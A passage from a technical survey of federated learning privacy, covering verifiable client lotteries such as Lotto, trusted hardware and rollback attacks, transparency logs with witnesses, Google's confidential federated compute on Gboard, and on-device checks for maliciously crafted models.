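$$\Pr[\text{outcome with the client}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[\text{outcome without the client}] + \delta$$

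and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. Here $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means that the server learns less from the client's participation, and every further round uses up some of the protection.

In *Lotto*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) calculated the effect of missing noise for 700 clients training a classifier of handwritten characters over 50 rounds, with 70 clients in each. The planned $\varepsilon$ was 6. If 40% of the participants left out their noise, the actual $\varepsilon$ after the last round was 11.8, which raised the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ from about 400 to about 130,000.

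Dropouts cause the same shortage of noise, because the noise they would have added is missing. *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy* (Jiang, Wang and Chen, 2022) has every client add more noise than necessary, in several separate pieces. The server later removes the surplus pieces, according to how many clients stayed. A dishonest server could understate the number of dropouts in order to remove too much noise. In a system that can tolerate losing 60% of the cohort, this could leave only 40% of the intended noise. To prevent this, each client signs the round number when it submits its update, and the server must produce a signature for every client it counts as present.

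To allow for colluders, they multiply the variance of each honest client's noise by

$$\frac{t}{t - T_C}$$

where $T_C$ is the largest number of colluders that the system is prepared for. With $t = 67$, one colluder costs 1.5% more noise, while 33 would nearly double it. The approach is cheap only if colluders are rare in the cohort, and they won't be if the server can choose them.

### Clients that select themselves

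A server that controls 1% of 100,000 clients has 1,000 colluders, more than enough to fill a cohort of a few hundred. Jiang and colleagues designed Lotto to keep the colluders' share of the cohort close to their share of the population. Each client makes a random draw to decide whether it takes part, and the other participants verify the draw.

Clients draw lots with a verifiable random function (VRF). A client feeds its secret key and the round number into the function and gets a random-looking number and a proof. Anyone with the client's public key can use the proof to check that the number is correct. Only one number has a valid proof for each key and round, so a client that draws a losing number can't draw again. Nobody without the secret key can predict the number.

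Suppose the server wants $s$ participants from a population of $n$, and the numbers range from 0 to $m$. Client $i$ wins if its number $\beta_i$ satisfies

$$\beta_i < \frac{\alpha s m}{n}$$

where $\alpha$ is an over-selection factor of about 1.3. With 200 places and 200,000 clients, each client wins with probability 1.3 × 200 / 200,000, or 0.0013. A round then runs as follows:

1. The server announces the round number and the population size. Each client checks that this size is no smaller than a minimum it knows in advance.
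2. Each client draws its number. The winners send their numbers and proofs to the server, and the others sit the round out.
3. The server keeps 200 of the winners, supposedly at random, and sends each of them the full list with everyone's number and proof.
4. Each client on the list checks that the round number is new and that the list has exactly 200 entries, including its own. It also checks that every number wins and that every proof is valid under the public key in the key directory.
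5. Each client signs the round number and the list. The server forwards the signatures, and a client continues only if everybody on its list has signed the same list.

The over-selection factor is necessary because independent draws don't produce a fixed number of winners. If the limit were set for an average of 200, fewer than 200 clients would win about half the time, and the server would have to abandon the round. With an average of 260, this rarely happens, since 200 is almost four standard deviations below the average. But the server can then discard about 60 winners, and a dishonest server will discard honest clients, which raises the colluders' expected share of the cohort by a factor of up to 1.3.

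The minimum population stops the server from making the lottery too easy to win. If the server claimed that only 400 clients existed, each client would win with probability 1.3 × 200 / 400, or 65%. About 650 of the 1,000 colluders would then hold valid winning numbers, and the server could fill almost the whole list with them. But honest clients that insist on a population of at least 200,000 would refuse to take part. The server gains nothing by exaggerating the population, because that lowers everyone's chances equally.

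However, the minimum has to rise with the real population. If the population grows to 400,000 and the clients still accept 200,000, about 520 clients win in each round. The server can discard 320 of them, which could raise the colluders' expected share to 2.6 times their share of the population.

The final exchange of signatures works like the signed survivor list, except that every client on the list must sign, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, so one phone that loses its connection at that moment stops the round. Even so, Lotto lengthened training rounds by at most about 10% in their tests.

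### How many colluders win a place

Suppose 1,000 of the 200,000 clients collude. Each wins with probability at most 0.0013, so on average 1.3 of them do. The server can keep all the colluders who win, but it can't produce valid proofs for those who lose. The chance that more than 10 of the 200 participants are colluders is therefore at most

$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{10} \binom{1000}{i} (0.0013)^i (0.9987)^{1000-i} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-7}$$

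or about 1.3 in ten million. Even over 1,000 rounds, the chance that this ever happens is only about one in 8,000. A server that picks the cohort itself can exceed 10 colluders whenever it likes.

Secure aggregation with a two-thirds threshold would need 134 shares in this cohort, and the false-dropout attack would need 68 colluders. The chance that so many colluders win is negligible. Jiang and colleagues put the chance of failure below nine in a million even with a threshold just above 53% of the cohort, where roughly ten colluders are enough. The two-round attack of Nguyen and colleagues also becomes impractical, since nearly all the same clients would have to win twice in a row.

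Lotto makes the differential privacy guarantee much stronger. Jiang and colleagues calculated $\varepsilon$ for the handwriting task with this population, an aggregation threshold of 70% of the cohort, $\delta$ equal to one over the population size, and the same noise setting throughout. With Lotto, $\varepsilon$ was 1.8, so a client's participation changes the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 6, apart from $\delta$. When the server could manipulate the selection, $\varepsilon$ was 265, and the corresponding factor has 116 digits, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. Both values are worst-case guarantees and don't measure how much an actual attack would reveal.

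These results depend on the share of colluders in the population. Lotto works with any share, but if half of the registered clients are Sybils, about half of the cohort will be too. Limiting the number of Sybils requires controlling who can register.

### Why the server should not know the draw in advance

Jiang and colleagues considered a simpler version in which the server randomly selects the clients. It puts each client's public key and the round number into an ordinary pseudorandom function and uses the outputs to choose clients. The participants can repeat the calculation because all its inputs are public. Within one round, this limits colluders as effectively as the VRF does.

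The weakness appears over many rounds. Since the inputs are public, the server can calculate every future draw before training starts, find the honest client that will win most often, and keep that client every time it discards surplus winners. This weakens the privacy guarantee, which has to cover the client that takes part most often. In the setting above, $\varepsilon$ rises from 1.8 to 2.3. With the VRF, the server cannot tell that an honest client has won until that client comes forward.

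Colluders can still calculate their own future draws because they know their secret keys. If they could also choose those keys, they could register last and try new keys until they found some that win in useful rounds. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a grinding attack on simpler lotteries. In Lotto, the key directory generates the VRF keys, so clients can't choose them.

Lotto's clients reject a round number that they have seen before, but the published steps don't require the numbers to be consecutive. A server that could skip numbers might look ahead for a round in which unusually many colluders are selected. This would help it little in the example above, because it would still be very unlikely to get the 68 colluders it needs. It would matter more with a larger share of colluders or a lower aggregation threshold. Clients could prevent it by accepting only the next number in sequence,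 although a phone that has been offline may not know which number is next.

### Randomness from the model or from a blockchain

Jiang, Wang and Chen, who later named their system Dordis, suggested using the model as the source of randomness. The server hashes the current global model, feeds the hash into a verifiable random function (VRF) with its own secret key, and uses the output to pick the participants. It sends the VRF proof along with the model. They argue that the server can't easily manipulate the model to get the participants it wants.

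A malicious server could probably still manipulate a cohort that is computed from the model. It can change one parameter slightly, calculate the resulting cohort, and repeat until the cohort suits it. The participants can confirm that the cohort was computed from the model, but not that the model is the true result of the previous round. If each client has a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection, the server needs about a thousand attempts to get a chosen target into the cohort. If a fifth of the population colludes, a random cohort of 200 contains the 68 colluders needed for the false-dropout attack about once in 400,000 draws, which is also feasible. In Lotto, the server can't test cohorts this way because honest clients' numbers depend on secret keys that it doesn't have.

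If clients also compared their participant lists, tying the cohort to the model would make it hard for the server to send them different models, because each model would produce a different list.

Nguyen and colleagues take the randomness from a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers maintain together. Everyone hashes the headers of a series of blocks added during the previous round. As long as at least one of those blocks comes from an honest participant in the blockchain, the server can't dictate the result, although it may be able to choose among a limited number of values. Each client feeds this result into its own VRF to find out whether it has won. Colluders gain nothing by trying out different keys, because they have to register their keys before anyone knows the random value.

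A dispute step then prevents the server from discarding honest winners. The server puts a short fingerprint of the list of winners on the blockchain and sends each winner a proof that it is on the list. A winner that receives no valid proof can post its winning number to the blockchain, and the blockchain's rules then require the server to include that winner. Lotto has no such step, so its bounds have to allow for the server discarding honest clients. But Lotto doesn't need a blockchain, and it can fix the size of the cohort exactly, while the number of participants in the blockchain scheme varies with the draw.

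### Repeating a draw inside protected hardware

A server could also run the selection inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that is isolated from the rest of the machine and can prove which program it is running (attestation). The server's operator can't alter the program or look inside. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that running an honest lottery there still isn't enough, because the operator controls everything that enters and leaves the TEE, as well as the data the TEE stores on disk.

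The operator can block honest clients' messages. In systems that accept whatever updates arrive before a deadline, it can let through only the target's update, so that the sum equals that update. The operator can also save the state of the TEE before the draw, look at the result, then restore the state and draw again until it gets a cohort it likes. Each draw is done correctly, but the clients see only the one that the operator keeps.

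The same method works on the summation. The operator can have the TEE add up the updates from a round with client 3's included, restore the earlier state, and add them up again without client 3's. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives client 3's exact update, because the other clients' updates are the same in both. Nguyen and colleagues' two-round attack gives only an approximation because the other clients train again between the rounds.

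Wu and colleagues use several servers with TEEs that keep a shared append-only record, so a server restored to an earlier state no longer matches the record. To prevent one server from hiding messages, the leading server must also collect reports from at least $f + 1$ servers on which clients' updates they have received. Here $f$ is the number of servers that may be faulty, so at least one report comes from an honest server.

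In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) found a similar problem in DP-FTRL, a training method that links the noise in different rounds so that it needs less overall. A dishonest server can run a round with client 3 and colluders who all submit zeros, then return to the saved state and run the round again with only colluders. If the noise is the same both times, subtracting the results leaves client 3's update without noise. A rule against repeated round numbers wouldn't help, because the second cohort has no honest client to enforce it.

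Their remedy is to have randomly chosen clients act as auditors, who must confirm that the TEE is working from the latest state before it completes a sum. The server can't ensure that its own clients are chosen, so a forged state passes only with a very small probability, for example one in a hundred million. Unlike Lotto, this doesn't require a random cohort, so it suits DP-FTRL, where the server may choose among all clients that haven't taken part too often.

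### After the draw

Lotto establishes which clients were selected, but it doesn't prove that the server uses the same clients in the rest of the round. Secure aggregation largely prevents the server from substituting others. An honest client shares masks and secrets only with the public keys on the signed list, so an outsider who joins later learns nothing from that client. The server can still pretend that some participants have dropped out, but it must keep at least $t$ of them. In a cohort of 200 with a threshold of 140, it could remove 60 honest clients, which would leave more than 130 honest updates in the sum if the cohort included one or two colluders.

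Other privacy methods may lack these safeguards. If the server can switch to a different set of participants in a later stage without telling clients, honest clients cannot detect the change on their own. Jiang and colleagues leave a general solution to future work.

Random selection also doesn't limit what several sums reveal together. *Armadillo* (2025) cites work by So and colleagues in which a server infers individual clients' data from the sums of many rounds. They propose partitioning the clients so that the server can't combine the sums in this way. Lotto checks each cohort separately and doesn't partition the clients like this.

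### Choosing the better devices

Many systems don't choose the cohort at random, because training goes faster if the server prefers phones that are quick and have useful data. Oort, a well-known method of this kind, scores each client by its response time and by how badly the current model performs on its data, since the model learns more from examples it gets wrong. Clients report the second figure themselves, so colluders can lie about it, and other clients can't check it because they don't see the data. Colluders could even be selected without lying if they used fast machines.

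Lotto compromises by letting the server exclude the worst clients before holding the lottery among the rest. In tests with 700 clients, Jiang and colleagues excluded those in the bottom 20% for either speed or data quality. Training then reached its target accuracy about as fast as with Oort, and 1.6 to 3 times as fast as with purely random selection.

Nobody can verify that the excluded clients were the worst, and a dishonest server will exclude only honest ones. If 5% of the population colludes and the server may exclude 75%, colluders can make up 20% of the clients that remain. Clients can limit the damage by refusing to take part if the remaining pool is smaller than the minimum population size. A federation has to decide how much extra collusion it will risk for faster training. The compromise also works poorly where only a few devices are good, since the server would have to exclude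 most of the population to find them.

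## Publishing the server's commitments in logs that anyone can read

The checks described so far all happen during a training round, among phones that may be online for only a few minutes. In that time a phone can compare hashes and verify a list of participants, but it can't find out what the server did yesterday or what it is sending to phones in another country. Some researchers therefore want the server to publish its commitments before clients rely on them, so that outsiders with more time and better tools can do most of the checking.

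*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) argues for a public log in a system at Google in which a phone verifies the server's software before uploading anything. In the simplest version, the phone compares the software's hash with a list of approved hashes and keeps a record that its owner can examine. To learn every version that any phone had ever accepted, an investigator might have to examine the records on every phone. If phones accept only software that appears in a public log, the investigator can read the log instead.

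### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public list of records. Its operator can add to the list, but can't change or remove earlier records unnoticed. Browsers already rely on such logs for the certificates that identify websites, under a system called Certificate Transparency.

Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, describe the usual construction, a hash tree. Suppose a log has four entries, $e_1$ to $e_4$. The operator hashes each entry to get $h_1$ to $h_4$, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains:

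$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad \mathrm{root}_4 = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

The root depends on every entry and on their order. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed statement is a checkpoint, and anyone who holds one can verify claims about the log without downloading the whole log.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For $e_3$, the operator supplies $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The client hashes $e_3$, combines the result with $h_4$ and then with $h_{12}$, and compares the outcome with the root in its checkpoint. The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, or about 20 for a million entries.

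A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a client holds an older checkpoint from when the log had three entries and its root was $H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_3)$. The operator supplies $h_{12}$, $h_3$ and $h_4$. The client computes the old root from $h_{12}$ and $h_3$, then the new root from all three hashes. If both roots match the checkpoints, the new log contains the three old entries, unchanged, and one more.

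Inclusion and consistency proofs do not rule out a split view, in which the operator keeps two logs and shows them to different people. Suppose entry 4 records the model for round 4, and it contains the hash C2 in the log shown to clients 1 and 2 but A7 in the log shown to client 3. Every client still gets valid proofs of both kinds, because each log correctly extends the same first three entries.

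However, the operator has now signed two different roots for a log of four entries. Anyone who obtains both checkpoints can prove that it cheated, and no later entry can reconcile the two logs. The operator must therefore keep the two groups of readers apart permanently. Doing so is difficult with readers who return every day, but much easier with phones that take part in one round and never look at the log again.

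### Comparing checkpoints

Observers can catch a split view most directly by showing one another the checkpoints they have received, which researchers call gossip. Client 1 and client 3 would notice that they had different roots as soon as they compared checkpoints. In Certificate Transparency, browsers could pass their checkpoints to monitors, which are organisations that read the whole log.

Gossip mostly catches cheating after it has happened. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, found that gossip can identify a log that shows different versions to different people. But a misbehaving log can still show a client an entry while hiding it from the monitor. The delay matters more in federated learning than in many other uses because, by the time anyone compares checkpoints, client 3 may have sent its update and the server may have read it. Evidence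 of the cheating can't make the data private again, though it could deter a company that cares about its reputation.

Clients also need a way to reach one another. *Fortress* (2026) proposes replacing a separate gossip channel with people's existing social connections. That could suit a messaging app, whose users already talk to their contacts, but the phones in a training round belong to strangers, and their messages pass through the server. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that direct communication between clients is hard to implement and doesn't scale, and they note that hardly anyone had deployed a gossip protocol by 2020.

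As of early December 2026, no published federated learning system appears to have clients gossip to compare the models they received. The closest scheme is probably Takagi and Hasegawa's, in which randomly chosen clients sign to confirm that the server's protected hardware is working from its latest state. In one setting, 129 of these clients are enough. They check evidence from the hardware but don't compare models with one another.

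### Witnesses who compare on the clients' behalf

Meiklejohn and colleagues give the job of comparing to witnesses, independent parties that follow the log and sign its checkpoints. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The log's operator sends each new checkpoint to all the witnesses.
2. Each witness that is online verifies the operator's signature and replies with the latest checkpoint it has stored.
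3. The operator sends a consistency proof from the stored checkpoint to the new one.
4. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new checkpoint. Otherwise, it can hand both checkpoints to an investigator.
5. A client asks the witnesses for recent checkpoints, which they sign, and accepts a checkpoint only if enough of them have signed it.

A witness that has stored the root for A7 won't accept the root for C2, because no consistency proof connects the two. The operator could still show one root to some witnesses and the other root to the rest. To prevent this, the client must require enough signatures that any two sets of signers have an honest witness in common. With $N$ witnesses, of which up to $F$ are dishonest, it needs

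$$Q = \frac{N + F + 1}{2}$$

signatures, rounded up if necessary. For 16 witnesses with up to 5 dishonest ones, $Q$ is 11, the same number as for the 16 aggregators that jointly sign a model in asynchronous training. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting checkpoints, so only one of them can collect enough signatures.

Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign. In this example, only 11 honest witnesses remain, so all of them would have to be online all the time. Meiklejohn and colleagues consider this unrealistic. A system designed for fewer dishonest witnesses can tolerate more downtime. For instance, with 17 witnesses and at most 2 dishonest ones, a client needs 10 signatures, so 5 of the 15 honest witnesses can be offline.

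The advantage over gossip is that a client can reject a split view before it relies on the log. A phone doesn't have to contact the witnesses, because the training server could deliver their signatures with the model and can't forge them. But the phone must know which witnesses to trust. If the server could choose them for client 3, it would choose witnesses it controls. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove their guarantee for clients that use the same set of witnesses as someone with a full copy of the log, and they leave changing that set to future research.

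Witness networks are still small. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 purpose-built devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, that supports several public logs. Volunteers in different places look after the devices, but one team, TrustFabric, operates the network and stakes its reputation on it, so signatures from all 15 devices don't amount to 15 independent checks.

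### What a log could prove about a training round

A federation could use such a log to make the server commit to both the model and the cohort. Before round $t$, the server would publish the entry

$$e_t = \big(t,\; H(\theta_t),\; C_t\big)$$

where $H(\theta_t)$ is the model hash and $C_t$ is a hash of the list of participants' public keys. It would then send each client the model, the list, the entry, an inclusion proof, and a checkpoint with the witnesses' signatures. Before training, the client would check that:

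- enough witnesses have signed the checkpoint
- the inclusion proof is valid and the entry is for the current round
- the model it received has the hash in the entry
- the list it received has the hash $C_t$ and includes its own key.

In the running example, the server tries to give client 3 the model with hash A7 and the other clients the one with hash C2. If it logs C2, client 3 finds a mismatch and stops. If it logs A7, clients 1 and 2 stop. Clients don't have to wait for a message from every other client, as they do when exchanging signed hashes, so a phone that loses its connection can't hold up the comparison.

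However, when the server logs A7, client 3's own check passes, as it can in the scheme with intermediate servers. Clients therefore still need honest partners even with a log, because colluding clients can ignore the mismatch.

An inclusion proof doesn't show that the server published only one model for a round, so the server can also cheat in a simpler way, without a split view. It can put two entries for round 4 in the same log, one with A7 and one with C2, and give each client an inclusion proof for the entry that matches its model. The witnesses will sign because the log has only grown. Someone who reads the log later will notice the duplicate, but by then the round is over.

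The federation can close this gap by fixing each entry's position, so that round 4 must be entry 4 in the log. A client can verify the position from the inclusion proof, because the position determines whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right. Fixed positions require a log that nobody else uses. Another option is a registry such as *Mog*, which Meiklejohn and colleagues built from hash trees. A client looks up a name, such as "round 4", and receives every value the server recorded under it, with a proof that the history is complete. Clients would reject any round with more than one value. If the server added C2 after client 3 had checked A7, clients 1 and 2 would see both values and stop.

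To check the cohort, clients could use the logged hash $C_t$ instead of the final exchange of signatures in Lotto, since every client can confirm that it has the same list. The server also doesn't have to publish the participants' names. But outsiders then can't judge whether the list looks suspicious, and even with a full list of keys, they couldn't tell which clients the server had invented. The server publishes $C_t$ before the round starts, so clients can't use it to detect lies about who dropped out later. Detecting those would take another log entry during the round, or the signed list of survivors that secure aggregation already uses.

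The log doesn't show that a model is harmless either. As transparency.dev points out, witnesses don't examine the contents of entries, so people who understand the application have to do that. If the log contains only a hash, they have nothing to examine. Outside scrutiny would require publishing the model itself, which a company that treats its weights as trade secrets is unlikely to do.

Clients must also refuse to train on a model without an inclusion proof, which shows that the model is in the log. Otherwise, the server can send them a crafted model and leave it out of the log. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that a log's guarantees cover only what is in it, so the surrounding system must ensure that every relevant event ends up in the log that users inspect.

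### Training records on a blockchain

Most published designs that record models in public use a blockchain, where no single operator can easily show different records to different clients. A phone benefits from this only if it verifies the blocks itself or asks several of the computers that maintain them. If it gets the records only from the training server, the server may be able to send it false ones.

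In *Blockchain-based Trustworthy Federated Learning Architecture* (2021), the central server hashes the global model after each aggregation and sends the hash to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. Anyone who has the model can compare its hash with this record. The clients also record hashes of their local models and of the data versions used to train them. The main aim is to let people trace how a model was produced, but a client could also use the record to check the model it receives.

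Other designs let clients check the server too late to protect their updates. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving and Publicly Auditable Federated Learning* (2024), the server publishes a record of masked gradients and masked models after training ends. A client can undo the recorded steps, starting from the final model, and check that it arrives at the initial model the server signed. The masks keep the gradients private during this audit. A client can detect that the server combined the gradients incorrectly, but only after sending all its updates.

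In *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026), the coordinator publishes every global model during training. The models go into a separate store, and their identifiers go on a blockchain. Clients pay a refundable deposit to take part. In a test with 200 clients and 12 rounds, the store ended up with 2,413 files, as we would expect from 2,400 client updates and 13 versions of the global model. The system therefore seems to handle updates individually and not as a masked sum.

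The design closest to a public record of both the model and the cohort is probably the one by Boitier, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastyc*. They replace the single server with $2f+1$ servers, of which up to $f$ may be dishonest. Clients register on a blockchain, and each round works like this:

1. Every server applies the same pseudorandom function to the list of registered clients, so all honest servers choose the same cohort. At least $f+1$ servers sign the hash of the cohort list, and the list goes on the blockchain.
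2. The chosen clients train and send their updates to all the servers.
3. An entry on the blockchain fixes which updates count. Each server combines exactly those.
4. When $f+1$ servers have signed the hash of the new model, the clients receive the signed hash. They download the model from a shared store and compare it with the hash.

Any $f+1$ signatures include at least one from an honest server, which has computed the result itself. Clients therefore learn that the model follows from the previous round's updates, which they couldn't learn from comparing hashes alone.

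Clients learn only that their models are nearly the same. Computers can round decimals differently, so honest servers get slightly different results from the same updates. Each server therefore accepts any model within a set distance of its own, and two slightly different models can both collect enough signatures. The distance only has to cover rounding errors, so a model crafted to silence clients should fall well outside it. But even small differences could cause false alarms if clients compared exact hashes, and masks that depend on the model might not cancel.

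The greater problem for client 3 is that every server receives its update individually. Boitier and colleagues suggest that clients blend their training examples and randomly flip the signs of the resulting values, so that an attacker would recover only scrambled mixtures. But the system doesn't use secure aggregation, and a dishonest server has no reason to send different models if it can study client 3's update directly. The system protects the model's quality much better than the privacy of updates.

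### Google's alternative: logging programs

Google has deployed public logs in federated learning on a large scale, but it uses them to publish programs rather than model hashes. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones no longer train the model. They upload encrypted training data, and Google's servers train the model inside trusted execution environments (TEEs).

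A phone receives an access policy with each task, which specifies the programs that may process its data. The system then works as follows:

1. The phone selects the data that the task needs.
2. It obtains a public encryption key from Google's key management service, which runs in TEEs. It checks that the service's software is in a public transparency log and that this software produced the key.
3. It checks that the access policy is in the log too.
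4. It encrypts the data, binds the policy to it cryptographically, and uploads the result. The phone's work is then finished.
5. Later, a TEE on the server asks the key management service for the decryption key. The service verifies which software the TEE is running and releases the key only if the policy allows that software.
6. The program trains the model on many people's data and releases the result with noise added for differential privacy.

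The policy that Google publishes contains the full text of the Python program that controls the training, along with hashes of the software that runs it. Anyone can rebuild this software from its public source code and check that the hashes match.

The key management service replaced the ledger, a component of the 2024 design. The ledger tracked how often programs had used each upload, so its work grew with the amount of data. According to the project's own documentation, google-parfait's *Confidential Federated Compute*, this made it a bottleneck. The training programs now keep these records, and the service protects the records against tampering.

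Google can legitimately publish many policies, and different phones can receive different ones, because the log's purpose is to show outsiders everything that could happen to anyone's data. With model hashes, by contrast, two entries for one round would be a sign of an attack. To see all the policies, outsiders need only watch the log for entries signed with Google's key. Eichner and colleagues also suggest requiring an independent auditor to sign each policy, but Google's production system didn't do this when they revised their paper in March 2025.

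In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) write that the log prevents split-view attacks, in which phones get different policies or different key management software. This holds only if the log shows everyone the same entries. In the design by Eichner and colleagues, the log is Rekor, which an independent non-profit operates for the Sigstore project. Phones trust the operator's signature on the inclusion proofs. Sigstore announced a redesigned version of the log in *Rekor v2 GA*. That version did not yet include witnesses, but Sigstore promised to add them soon.

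### Why the other clients matter less

Google's new system isn't federated learning by the usual definition, which requires raw data to stay on the device. Daly and colleagues use a broader definition that Google researchers proposed in 2024. It allows training to happen anywhere, as long as clients keep control over their data, which programs may use it, and how those programs anonymise the results. Google's earlier system sent only model updates to the server and protected them with secure aggregation. The new one puts much more sensitive material in Google's data centres and relies on the TEEs to keep it private.

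In return, this design prevents several attacks. The server doesn't send phones a model to train, so it can't send client 3 a different one. There are no pairwise masks for colluding clients to reveal. The server can still upload data from invented phones, but this helps it less than before because the program adds all the noise inside the TEE, leaving colluders no share of it to omit. Even if every other upload is fake and the server subtracts those uploads from the result, the noise still covers client 3's contribution.

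Phones could also get this protection if they did the training themselves. Eichner and colleagues describe a version in which phones compute updates and TEEs add them up. The server could still send client 3 a different model. But the program would limit the size of client 3's update and add noise to the sum, so the server would see only a noisy result even if every other client contributed zeros.

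The protection depends on the program adding noise to everything it reveals. Cheu and colleagues give an example from a related system for collecting statistics. To decide how much noise to add, the system estimates the 83rd percentile of the number of categories that each person's data falls into. An attacker who wants to know whether Alice's data falls into one category or two could add 82 fake people with one category each and 17 with two. When the 100 people are sorted by number of categories, Alice is 83rd, so the percentile equals her number of categories. Even if the system keeps the percentile secret, the attacker can estimate it from the amount of noise in the final result. Google therefore adds noise to the percentile too. The log would accept a program with a leak like this, so someone reading the published policy would have to notice the flaw.

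Google can also keep parts of a program secret, such as the design of a model or a step that processes each person's data. Differential privacy still holds as long as the secret step processes one person's data at a time and carries nothing over to the next person. If it had access to everyone's data at once, it could replace every record with a copy of one person's. The noise is meant to hide a single person's contribution, so it would then be far too weak. The published part of the program has to enforce this separation, and outsiders can check that it does.

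Restarts must also be limited, because a server that can repeat a round may get the same result several times with different noise and average the noise away. Suppose a program runs 1,000 rounds, releases the model every 10 rounds, and saves its progress after each round. If it crashes during round 206, it may resume from the progress saved after any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier, because it has already released the model from round 200. The key management service records the latest release, so the operator can't restore an older state unnoticed. The operator also can't wipe this record by restarting the whole service, because that destroys the decryption keys.

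Clients can verify which programs may use their data, but not exactly when that access ends. The service deletes its keys after a set period, but it gets the time from the operator, who could slow the clock after phones have uploaded their data.

### Results on the Android keyboard

Google uses the system to train language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. For a Japanese model, it collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. The earlier system, in which phones trained the model themselves, took 38 days to run 3,000 rounds for a comparable model. Of the 35.5 million phones available to that earlier system, only 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. In the new system, a phone needs to be available only long enough to prepare and upload its data.

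Daly and colleagues also compared an English model from the new system with the one then in production, in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. With either model, people typed about as fast and corrected suggestions about as often. Training the new model took three weeks, compared with two months for the production model.

The new model also used about a third of the privacy budget. Daly and colleagues measure this budget with a quantity called zCDP, usually written $\rho$, which was 0.215 for the new model and 0.641 for the production model after an adjustment for differences in method. A standard formula converts it into the $\varepsilon$ of ordinary differential privacy:

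$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

If $\delta$ is one in ten billion, $\varepsilon$ is about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. The improvement is substantial, but it looks smaller on this scale than the factor of three.

Most of the improvement comes from collecting the data in advance. The earlier system had to use whichever phones were available, while the new one can spread each person's data evenly over the training. In a comparison over 5,000 rounds, the new system used any one phone's data at most 3 times, with at least 1,822 rounds between uses, while the earlier system used it up to 8 times, with as few as 561 rounds between uses. The training method needs less noise for the same protection when the uses are fewer and further apart.

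The log and the TEEs also let outsiders read the program that adds the noise and check the privacy guarantee themselves. Previously, phone owners could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on their own devices, but they couldn't verify what Google's servers did.

So far, Google has used the system only for small models, with up to 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environment and faster communication between the machines that share the work.

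## Inspecting the received model on the device

A client can test the model it receives before it sends anything. It needs only the parameters, its own data and, for some tests, a model it kept from an earlier round. It doesn't need messages from other clients, their keys or a change to the server's protocol, so the tests work even if every other member of the cohort is a Sybil client. They can also expose a crafted model that the server sends to every client, which comparing hashes would not detect.

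They can't expose a passive server, and they don't help the target of gradient suppression, whose model is the honest one.

### Refusing to send an empty update

The simplest test, already mentioned as a defense against gradient suppression, is for the client to refuse to send an update of zeros. The gradient of the last layer's bias usually stays nonzero even under suppression, so the client should look for whole layers of zeros rather than an update that is entirely zero. False alarms do little harm, because an almost empty update would contribute almost nothing to the round.

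This test misses the canary attack because the attack's two extra zeros don't stand out. It also misses gradient suppression with a well-trained model, whose gradients are small but not zero. To detect that suppression, a client has to know what gradient size is normal.

### Parameters that training would not produce

Early active attacks added layers to the network. Clients can easily notice the extra layers because they know the agreed architecture. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) points out that such an attack may fail even if no client checks, because the standard functions for loading parameters either report an error or ignore layers that the client's copy of the network lacks. Later attacks change only the values of the parameters.

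Some of these changes are still easy to spot. The division that recovers a private image from a gradient works on a layer that receives the whole image. Most image networks start instead with convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture and pass on processed features. An attacker can make these filters copy the image to the next layer by setting all their entries to zero except one. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023), this changes about 98% of the weights in ResNet18, a common image network.

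Their test divides the largest entry of each filter in the first layer by the sum of all the others, ignoring signs. A filter with nine equal entries scores 1/8, and a copying filter scores infinity. Garov and colleagues computed this for eight checkpoints from ordinary training and four models crafted by a subtler method, and all twelve scored below 0.3.

Clients can also look for very large parameters. Fishing, an attack from 2022, manipulates the last layer so that one example, or one class of examples, dominates the update. *Geminio* (Shan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest parameter was about 2,773 in a model crafted this way and 0.35 in a clean one. In a model crafted for the paper's own attack, the largest was 1.64, nearly five times the clean value. A client could use that difference only if it knew how much the maximum varies among honest models.

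### One example that dominates the update

Fishing works because the update is almost entirely the gradient of one example. The client can check for this directly, since it can compute the gradient of each of its examples separately. The disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio (D-SNR) of Garov and colleagues compares the largest of these gradients with all the others together:

$$\text{D-SNR} = \max_{W} \; \frac{\max_i \lVert g_i^W \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert g_i^W \rVert - \max_i \lVert g_i^W \rVert}$$

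Here $g_i^W$ is the gradient from example $i$ for the weights $W$ of one layer, and the double bars denote length. The client computes the ratio for every convolutional and fully connected layer and keeps the highest value, because one exposed layer is enough for an attack.

If four photographs have gradients of length 2 in every layer, the ratio is 2/6, or 0.33. If one of them instead has a gradient of length 60 in some layer, the ratio there is 60/6, or 10. The ratio is always infinite for a batch with only one example, which is reasonable because there are no other examples to hide it.

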